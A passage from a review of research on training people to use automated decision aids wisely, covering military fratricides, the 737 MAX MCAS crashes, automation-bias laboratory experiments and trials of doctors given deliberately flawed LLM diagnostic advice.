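The main training problem was that the crews had practiced together too little. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. An earlier joint exercise at sea had lasted two days, and a strike group official complained that the crews had worked through a list without time to find out what did not work and try something else. The investigation also found that the group had fewer training opportunities before deployment than expected, and that this made it harder for the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft to work together.

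Yet the crews had been trained in "forceful backup", the Navy's expectation that people challenge a decision that looks wrong. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), investigators found that people across the strike group had enough time and information to prevent the shooting but did not provide this backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, said that, apart from the equipment faults, the watchstanders were neither adequately trained nor proficient. Both statements can be true if certification did not show that people could do the job under pressure. Patriot units had made a similar mistake by treating success in drills as proof of readiness for combat.

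The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in the ship's combat system and started 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation. Because the repairs and the training initiatives overlap, it will be difficult to tell whether training caused any drop in mistaken identifications.

### The function missing from 737 MAX training

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, pilots lacked even a basic description of the automation. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It activated automatically, so it was not a decision-support tool, but pilots still had to recognise and stop a wrong activation.

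In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading, killing 157.

Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know how MCAS worked because a false activation would look like a runaway stabiliser, and they already had a procedure for that emergency. They would switch off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and trim the aircraft by hand. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training short. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had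 promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Pilots of the previous 737 model moved to the MAX after a computer-based course.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

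In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board identified a flaw in how Boeing had checked its assumptions about pilots. The simulator sessions reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. In the accidents, that failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had several apparent problems to diagnose at once, instead of the one the test pilots had faced. Indonesian investigators listed both the mistaken assumptions and the lack of guidance on MCAS among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

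Pilots who knew that MCAS relied on a single sensor might have connected the false stall warning with the moving stabiliser, but it is harder to say how much this would have helped. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta, although nobody had taught them about MCAS either. The Ethiopian crash happened after Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about the fault and told them the procedure for handling it. Flight data indicate that the crew switched off the motor but could not trim the fast-moving aircraft by hand, and that MCAS activated again after electric power was restored.

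The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 with changes to both the aircraft and the training. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. Before flying the MAX, pilots had to complete ground instruction and a session in a full flight simulator. They saw MCAS work as intended near a stall, trimmed by hand after a runaway stabiliser, and dealt with a false sensor reading during take-off. It is impossible to tell from the aircraft's later record how much the training contributed, because the software changed too.

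### Crews who had the same training and no accident

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, and nine of them destroyed ballistic missiles. The successful crews had gone through the same Army training system as the crews who shot down the two jets, so rote drills alone cannot explain the difference. When all crews have had a certain kind of training, investigators will find that every crew involved in an accident had it, whether or not it raises the risk.

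Two shootings in 11 engagements is 18%, a figure that the Army's critics often repeat. Even if the engagements were independent samples of Patriot's performance, 11 is so few that the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure also leaves out every friendly aircraft that a crew tracked and did not shoot. The Defense Science Board noted in its public summary that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very small chance of error in each one could have produced both shootings.

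The same difficulty applies to the Gettysburg. An investigation of one shooting does not compare ships, and more than 30 US warships took part in the fighting in the region, some with similar IFF faults. To estimate the value of joint training, the Navy could check whether crews that had practised longer with their groups misidentified aircraft less often, counting mistakes they corrected in time.

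Hawley's charge of hindsight bias concerned the Patriot tactical director, whom the Army board recommended reprimanding because it found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley disagreed, and doubted that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. The Navy's investigators similarly judged the Gettysburg captain against the "totality of information" available to him, which they could assemble without being under attack. That information may well have been sufficient, but the captain had to pick out the important parts without knowing in advance which they were, and about a minute separated the first missile from the second.

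Hawley's 1992 paper partly answers the charge of hindsight, since he wrote it 11 years before the shootings. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". However, Hawley warned of general problems with automation, and such a warning does not establish how often those problems will lead to a shooting or how many shootings a better course would prevent.

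Operational tests can avoid some of these limits because evaluators can record correct decisions as well as errors and can prepare crews in different ways. The unit in the 2006 Patriot test had missed its training objectives. Evaluators saw its crews make mistakes, but without a better-prepared unit for comparison, they could not tell how many of those mistakes better training would have prevented.

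## Experiments on teaching system logic and exposing trainees to failures

In a laboratory, researchers can train two groups differently, give both the same faults and count the errors, whereas accident investigators cannot rerun a shooting with a better-prepared crew. Some researchers have taught one group how a device works and had another memorize its procedures. Others have let trainees see an automated aid fail, to test whether this makes them check its advice more carefully than a warning does.

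### Learning a control panel with and without an explanation

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) asked 40 people to learn ten procedures for a small control panel with a power switch, a selector, two push buttons and four lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash, or to report that this was impossible. Two procedures covered normal operation and eight covered malfunctions.

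Half of the participants learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a description and diagram of the system behind the panel, and had to answer every quiz question correctly before continuing. They read that the panel fired the phasers, or energy weapons, of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster, then to two accumulators that stored it, and then from whichever accumulator the operator selected to the phasers. They also learned which switch or light belonged to which component. Both groups then had identical training in the procedures.

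People who had studied the explanation learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 seconds for the rote group. Over ten procedures this saved them about 760 seconds, but they had spent 1,141 seconds on the explanation. At that rate, the course would have needed about 15 procedures for the saving to equal the time spent on the explanation. This estimate may be too low, because most of the saving came from three procedures. One was the first procedure learned, and the other two introduced the idea of switching accumulators when one had failed.

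The group that had studied the explanation also did better a week later, handling 78% of test trials correctly against 71% for the rote group. The groups differed more in how often they took short cuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some procedures inefficient, requiring trainees to go through the whole firing sequence even when an unlit lamp already showed that it would fail. Where a short cut existed, the group with the explanation took it 48% of the time and the rote group 16%, although nobody had taught either group the short cuts.

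In one malfunction, however, the explanation did not help. The main accumulator's light was on, which meant that power had reached it and the phasers must be broken. Switching to the other accumulator was pointless, but most people in both groups tried it. A week after training, the rote group handled this malfunction correctly in 21% of trials and the group with the explanation in only 11%. The group with the explanation had learned everything they needed to work out the answer, but they seem to have relied on a simple rule of trying one accumulator and then the other.

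In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked ten people to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The first time through the malfunctions, the five people with the diagram needed an average of 9.2 actions for each one, and the five without it needed 23.1. Those without it often pressed buttons that could not have worked, for instance with the power off, and some suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. By their third time through, the group without the diagram needed only 8.2 actions, so trial and error had eventually made them efficient too. Trial and error is acceptable for learning a harmless panel, but a missile crew cannot learn their system's faults that way in combat.

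### Which parts of the explanation helped

The description of the phasers mixed an entertaining story, some explanation of each component's purpose, and the connections between components and controls. Kieras (1984) separated these in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. Thirty people had to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations. Some learned the connections with the *Star Trek* story, and others learned them without it, from a diagram in which the phasers had become a meaningless "pulser". Another group read a text of similar length about the invented physics of phasers, including antimatter and "energon rings", that did not mention the controls. The last group received no explanation.

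People who knew the connections needed 6.3 actions on average, whether or not they had the story, compared with 21.0 for people who did not know them. Among the people who did not, those who had read about the physics averaged 17.7 actions and those with no explanation averaged 24.3, but this difference was not statistically significant. Each of these two groups had only five people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

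Kieras and Bovair argued that people benefit from knowing how a device works when this lets them infer what to do. On this view, the knowledge can be shallow and incomplete as long as it connects what operators see and do to what happens inside the device. It adds little if the procedure is simple or already well practised; most people, for example, can use a telephone without knowing anything about the exchange.

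In ACAS training, the lesson about transponders provides this kind of useful knowledge, while a lecture on how radio waves travel would be more like teaching the physics of energon rings. The comparison is limited because the phaser panel followed fixed rules and gave no advice. Someone who knew the panel's connections could often deduce exactly which component had failed, but knowing what information a statistical classifier uses seldom lets an operator deduce that a particular output is wrong.

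### Rules or system knowledge when the faults change

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) list four ways to teach fault-finding that Morris and Rouse identified in 1985. Instructors can teach the theory behind the system, give trainees practice, guide them in using what they know about the system, or guide them in following rules. Courses usually mix these methods.

*Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007), a later study by the same three researchers, compared training that emphasized system knowledge with training that emphasized procedures. Two groups trained for six hours on a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin. Both groups then ran the system for three hours, with familiar and unfamiliar faults and with loud noise during the middle hour.

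The group trained in system knowledge controlled the cabin better, especially when faults were complex or less familiar. But the group trained in procedures did better on lower-priority tasks that required managing several demands at once, and noise disturbed them less, possibly because reasoning from a model of the system takes attention away from other tasks. For example, a missile officer who works out from first principles why a track has turned red may judge that track more accurately but overlook another.

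Hockey and colleagues concluded that training for safety-critical work should develop both skills. Their result supports Bainbridge's view that procedures cannot cover every event, but also shows a drawback of relying on understanding alone. It does not show how to divide a course between the two, because each group's training had one emphasis and the experiment did not compare different mixtures.

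### A simulator that records what people check

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology adapted the cabin simulator and added an automated aid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes their version. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits on its own. When a component fails, an alarm comes on and the aid names the fault. Some versions of the aid also list the steps for dealing with it, and the most automated version carries them out once the operator agrees.

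The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer records everything the operator looks at. Manzey and colleagues compared this record with the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis, usually two to four of them. This let them measure complacency without relying on what people said about their own trust. Participants also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random, so they always had something else to do.

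In one of their experiments, many students followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid despite being warned that it could err. The researchers taught 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand. The next day, 14 students continued without help and 42 worked with one of three versions of the aid. The researchers told these 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before starting a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses in the experiment, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students working without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of the 18 would probably have done so too without the aid's wrong diagnosis.

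Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. Students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who followed the wrong diagnosis did not slow down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. A trainer who checks only whether operators open the right screens would miss this problem.

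### Seeing the aid fail during training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarises an earlier experiment in which Manzey's group tested whether trainees would check an aid more carefully if they had seen it fail. All 24 participants heard that failures were possible, but only some encountered false diagnoses during training. Those who did later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid was silent.

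Manzey and colleagues reported that 21% of all the participants followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis. That is only five people, so it is hard to tell how much the extra checking reduced commission errors.

Bahner and colleagues then tested the effect of exposing trainees to missed alarms instead. They recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. In a four-hour session, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the aid and were told that it could fail and that they should cross-check the system. During the training that followed, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten faults for half of the students, but failed to report two of the ten for the others. The students in this second group had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute exercise how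 well they had done.

All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training inspected the system more often before faults occurred (19.1 clicks a minute) than those who had only heard the warning (14.4).

The difference in omission errors was much larger, though the groups were very small. At the first missed alarm, 8 of the 10 warned-only students (80%) failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 2 of the 11 (18%) who had met missed alarms in training. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned-only students had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. The training therefore let people make their mistake in an exercise instead of on the job. This could be the main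 purpose of such a course in air defence, where a single missed track may be a missile heading for the ship.

Experiencing missed alarms did not make students check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. Overall, 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks because, by the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, the warned-only group had also experienced two missed alarms, leaving no group without such experience. The measurements of checking during the first nine faults are better evidence, because only one group had experienced a missed alarm by then. Still, it is striking that 74% of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis when they had all just seen the aid fail twice.

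### Why the lesson stays with one kind of failure

Bahner and colleagues think that operators treat the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions and trust each according to its record. This is reasonable, because a failure in one function need not mean that the other is unreliable. Lee and See's account of appropriate trust also supports judging functions separately, because people can then keep using the parts of a system that work.

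Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses also call for different habits. To catch a missed alarm, operators have to check the system when nothing seems to be happening, while to catch a wrong diagnosis they have to check the readings that would contradict it after the alarm sounds. Trainees who met missed alarms practised the first habit and received feedback on it, but every diagnosis they saw in training was correct. This may even have encouraged them to accept diagnoses, although the experiment did not test this.

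In other research by Muir and Moray, which Bahner and colleagues mention, people who came to distrust one function of a system also distrusted others. The Berlin results may therefore depend on how clearly operators can tell the functions apart. In the simulator, silence and a written diagnosis are easy to distinguish. On an air-defence screen, a track in the wrong colour could result from a faulty classification or a faulty friend-or-foe reply, and an operator might not know which function had failed.

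A later experiment with a similar simulator found the same limit after a longer gap. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair system. For one group the system worked perfectly, for another it sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and for the third it sometimes missed them. A week later, everyone spent three hours with a system that made both kinds of mistake. People who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault. Misdiagnoses also caused far more bias-related errors overall than missed faults did. The groups trusted the system to different degrees at the end of training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

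One dramatic failure in an exercise is therefore not enough. A Patriot course that shows the computer mistaking a jet for a missile may make crews check classifications, but they may remain just as slow to notice an aircraft that the radar has dropped. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of each automated function. That is practical for an aid with two functions, but a tool with many functions can fail in more ways than a course has time to stage, so the trainer will have to choose the most likely or most dangerous ones.

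### First and second failures

The clearest evidence that exposure to failures can reduce commission errors comes from Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010). They tested 88 engineering students with the most automated version of the aid. All had learned to diagnose faults by hand, passed a test, and been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the experimental session. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

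Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20%) followed this last diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen it fail once (5%). Because so few students made the error, the results are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 2 to 30 percentage points. Receiving 20 correct diagnoses in between rather than 5 made no significant difference.

An early failure made the students' trust drop sharply, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. Among students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap lasted throughout the two-hour session. A trainer who relied on a trust questionnaire might have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off.

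Reichenbach and colleagues also stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided about the last diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Another four had opened them but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

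So an operator can go wrong by skipping the check, by checking without attention, or by believing the tool over the evidence. Seeing a failure gives people a reason to check, but it may not keep them attentive after hundreds of checks. Before trainees open a reading, an instructor could ask them what it should show if the diagnosis is right. Trainees would then have to compare their prediction with the actual reading, though none of these experiments tried this.

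### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It adds that the bias affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments, so the statement needs careful reading.

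The experiments support the claim that training cannot prevent automation bias if "prevent" means eliminate, but contradict it if the claim means that training makes no difference. In one study, the share of students who missed a fault that the aid did not report (an omission error) fell from 80% to 18% after exposure to this kind of failure. In another, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis (a commission error) fell from 20% to 5% after exposure to wrong diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues themselves wrote in 2012 that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure to automation bias.

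The review's claim is better supported for instructions. Despite explicit warnings, 43% of students followed a wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 80% missed an unreported fault in another. The medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment also made many errors, even though they knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong. The Berlin experiments show that a warning is not enough and that adding experience helps. They cannot show whether people would have done even worse without the warning, because everyone received it.

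The "experience" in these experiments also included feedback. In the study of missed alarms, students recorded the faults they noticed and received feedback from an experimenter. A course that staged the same failures without telling trainees what they had missed might achieve less. In Reichenbach's experiment, the failure came at the beginning of the work session, and the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. Many real tools give no such signal, so a doctor who accepts a wrong reading of an electrocardiogram may never learn of the error.

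The experiments establish the direction of the effects better than their size, and their error rates are not a reliable guide to other settings. Even among similar students using much the same simulator, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 74%. Differences in preparation may explain some of this variation. Reichenbach and colleagues, for example, admitted only people who had passed a practical test.

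### From students to working operators

Engineering students are a reasonable substitute for control-room staff, and Manzey and colleagues considered them more or less similar to the people who use such systems. They are less suitable as substitutes for radar crews or ward doctors with years of experience. Experienced operators may notice contradictory evidence sooner, but they have also had longer to get used to a tool that is nearly always right.

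A bigger difference between the experiments and real work is the time they cover. Manzey and colleagues note that trust and checking habits develop over months and years in real work, but their experiments had to compress this into a few hours. The better checking that followed an early failure lasted for 20 correct diagnoses. If a tool in real use is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and an operator sees 20 outputs per shift, the operator will meet an error about once every 50 shifts. These experiments don't show whether a failure staged in training would still influence checking by then.

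Failures were also far more common in the laboratory. In the study of missed alarms, the aid failed on 2 of the 10 training faults and 3 of the 14 test faults. At such rates, trainees who check the aid soon catch an error, whereas operators of a tool that rarely errs spend a great deal of effort confirming that it is right before they catch one.

### Rejecting good advice

A trainee who has seen a tool fail may also start to reject correct advice. The experiments on exposure focused on wrong diagnoses and missed alarms, and did not report how often exposed students overruled a correct diagnosis. Reichenbach's students checked more after an early failure, without taking significantly longer, which suggests that doubt led them to look at the evidence. But they could resolve their doubts because the simulator gave them readings that clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. An operator who cannot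 check an output independently, or has no time to, can act on doubt only by rejecting the advice.

Rejecting an aid can reduce overall accuracy even when the aid sometimes misleads people. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students without an aid diagnosed about 91% of ordinary faults correctly, while those with the aid diagnosed almost all of them correctly. Across 19 faults, 18 of which the aid diagnosed correctly, an average student would have made about 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and about 17.3 without it, even though 43% of the aided students accepted its one wrong diagnosis. The aid may still not have been worth having, because one serious commission error may do more harm than several ordinary mistakes.

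An invented example shows how easily overcorrection could cancel the benefit of exposure. Suppose that a tool is wrong in 5 outputs out of 100, and that training reduces the share of wrong outputs an operator accepts from 20% to 5%, roughly as in Reichenbach's experiment. The operator will make 0.75 fewer commission errors per 100 outputs. But if the training also makes the operator reject an extra 0.8% of the 95 correct outputs, the total number of errors will be about the same as before. If the tool is wrong only once in 1,000 outputs, fewer than two extra rejections per 10,000 correct outputs will cancel the gain.

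This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but they rarely are. The acceptable number of extra rejections depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how quickly the operator can check a doubtful output. Trainers need to test operators on correct outputs as well as wrong ones to find out whether a course has improved their judgment of advice or only made them more suspicious. The test needs enough correct outputs to detect a small rise in rejections.

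## Trials of training for people who use AI advice

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis for almost any patient and give fluent reasons for it, even when the diagnosis is wrong. AI literacy courses try to prepare people for this by teaching them what such systems can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested how doctors who had taken such a course coped with wrong advice.

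Researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive recommendations without errors and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against them, and the next steps they proposed.

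Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages apparently include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Some doctors therefore never saw the errors, and those who did probably lost more than the average.

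### A trial in which everyone had training

All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors were still vulnerable, but not whether the course had helped them. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points, or 14, or even fewer if the course made people trust the model more. Rismani and colleagues suspected that their lessons on how an AI writing assistant works had that effect.

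To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to assign doctors at random to take it or not, and then give wrong recommendations to half of each group. The benefit would be the untrained doctors' loss minus the trained doctors' loss. Such a trial would have to be large. With 44 doctors, the margin of error on the 14-point loss was almost 6 points. Adding 44 untrained doctors would give a margin of about 8 points on the difference between the two losses. The trial could therefore easily fail to detect a reduction in the loss from 20 points to 14.

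The comparison group in Qazi's trial also received correct advice rather than none, so a doctor who did badly on a case with a wrong recommendation may have followed it, or may just have lacked the help the comparison group received. Lyell's prescribing experiment, by contrast, had included cases without alerts.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that bad information from any source harms reasoning. If so, a colleague's mistaken note might have lowered the scores as much as ChatGPT's wrong advice did. The argument matters for deciding what to teach. A course about computers makes sense if doctors trust computers too readily, but if they accept plausible suggestions from anyone, they need practice in checking any suggestion against the patient's symptoms and test results. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving doctors the same wrong recommendation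 and telling some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a colleague.

### How much trained doctors gain from the model

The same group had also tested whether trained doctors benefit from having an LLM at all. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors took AI training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources with or without an LLM. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% per case and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. The gain is large enough that a lack of useful help could account for much of the 14-point loss in the trial of wrong advice, although the two trials tested separate groups of doctors.

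The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The marking scheme may explain part of the gap, since it gave points for setting out evidence and next steps in full, which an LLM does readily. But the doctors probably overlooked or rejected some good suggestions too. A course therefore also has to teach people to use more of a model's good advice.

Earlier, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning. One proposed explanation was that the doctors lacked prompting skill. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* likewise suggests that LLMs may help more when doctors also receive AI-literacy training. The contrast between Goh's result and the 27.5-point gain fits this idea, but neither trial assigned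 training at random. The trials also involved different doctors at different times, and the Pakistani doctors without an LLM scored so low that they had a lot of room to improve.

### Telling trained doctors when to check

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a display could help trained doctors avoid accepting wrong recommendations by pointing out which ones deserve a closer look. They recruited 72 doctors. According to the trial listing on DecenTrialz, participants needed at least 10 hours of structured LLM training, including hands-on practice. The doctors worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

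One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. For each rating, the researchers averaged the assessments of three LLMs from different model families. Doctors who saw the added information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

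Neither group in the 2026 trial had error-free recommendations, so nobody knows how large the loss was with the newer model, and the trial doesn't show that the prompts recovered about half of the earlier 14-point loss. The trial also tested the two prompts together, so it did not measure their separate effects. The light seems more likely to have produced the benefit, because it points to particular recommendations, while the benchmark figure is only an average.

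Besides reminding doctors to think, the light gave them the combined opinion of three other models, so a doctor could have scored better simply by rejecting any recommendation with a red light. That may be a sensible way to work, but doctors would then have to judge when to trust the light instead of when to trust ChatGPT. LLMs learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes, so a wrong recommendation can get a green light. To find out whether the prompts improve doctors' judgement, researchers would need to include cases in which the light is wrong.

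### Teaching from selected examples

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a way to choose practice examples that show operators where a particular tool is strong or weak. General training on LLMs does not cover this.

Their method starts with questions whose answers are known. For each one, a program estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. It assumes that people facing a new case recall similar ones and do what worked then. The program looks for the example that would prevent the most errors if the trainee applied its lesson to similar cases. It adds that example to the course and repeats the search, taking into account what the trainee should already have learned. It skips examples of AI mistakes that trainees would have rejected anyway, because those would prevent no errors.

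Trainees first answer the chosen question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then see the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have relied on the AI. Next, to learn the limits of the lesson, they see one more example where it applies and a fairly similar one where the opposite choice is better. Finally, they write a rule in their own words, such as "AI is good at questions about music".

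Mozannar and colleagues tried this on 150 online workers, in three groups of 50, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group studied nine examples chosen by the new method, another studied examples chosen by an existing method, and the last had no lessons. Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback.

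The group taught by the new method scored about the same overall as the untaught group (58.2 and 57.6 out of 100). But the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the taught groups had to rely on what they had learned. On the questions people chose to answer themselves, those taught by the new method scored 67.6 and the untaught group 57.6, so the lessons seem to have helped people recognise questions they could handle better than the AI.

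Only 25 of the 50 people taught by the new method worked out the right lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 taught by the existing one. Those 25 scored about 9 points higher than the rest of their group, but the researchers could not assign people at random to understand the lesson, so they may simply have been better readers. The other 25 missed a pattern that was much cleaner than any real tool's, so instructors have good reason to state the rule instead of leaving people to discover it.

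Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used written descriptions to teach people when to rely on an AI. The researchers first recorded how people performed alone and when they chose to use the AI. A program then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. An LLM described each group, and the program improved the description by finding cases that it wrongly included or left out. One description became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night". Trainees practised on a case from each group, received feedback, and then read the description along with the AI's and people's accuracy on such cases. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

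In one study, participants judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. In another, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Everyone who worked with the AI, whether or not they received lessons, read a card describing what the tool did, the data behind it and its average accuracy.

| Who decided, and with what preparation | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on exam questions |
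|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Card, practice and feedback, without descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |
| Card and full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card and full lessons, plus advice during use on whether to rely on the AI | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Card, plus advice during use on whether to rely on the AI | 81.4% | 69.8% |

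On traffic lights, the full lessons raised accuracy significantly, by 5.4 points over the card alone. Practice and feedback without the descriptions did not produce a significant gain, and Mozannar and colleagues took this as a sign that familiarity with the task could not explain the benefit of the full lessons. But the full lessons beat practice and feedback by only 2.2 points, and with about 50 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 2 points in favour of practice and feedback to 6 points in favour of the full lessons. The two courses also used different examples.

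The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. The AI scored about 20 points higher than people working alone, so relying on it was usually a good choice even without a lesson. GPT-3.5 also showed a short explanation with each answer, which sometimes included a warning that the question lacked enough information. Example-based training may therefore be most useful when the person and the tool are about equally good but make different mistakes.

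These lessons apply to one version of one tool. Qazi's group used ChatGPT-4o in 2025 and ChatGPT-5.1 in the trial it posted in 2026. A doctor who had memorised the older model's weak points might have doubted the newer one where it was reliable. Whenever the tool changes, someone has to test it again and update the course.

### Practising a good strategy before having a choice

An instructor can also teach a way of working that does not depend on a list of the tool's weaknesses. *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that operators like to choose when to switch on an aid, but often choose badly and tend to gather too little evidence.

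Participants judged the movement patterns of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a large amount of evidence and use the aid. When they could later choose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often, but they still performed better than on trials without it.

Patton and colleagues concluded that early experience of a good strategy can improve later decisions, and that a short exposure may be enough. But the improvement over unaided trials combines the effect of that experience with the help the aid provided. A clearer test would compare these participants with people who had the same aid and a free choice from the start. The drop in evidence-gathering is also a warning to trainers, because it began as soon as the requirement ended. A course could combine compulsory checking with staged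 failures of the tool.

### What people already know about AI

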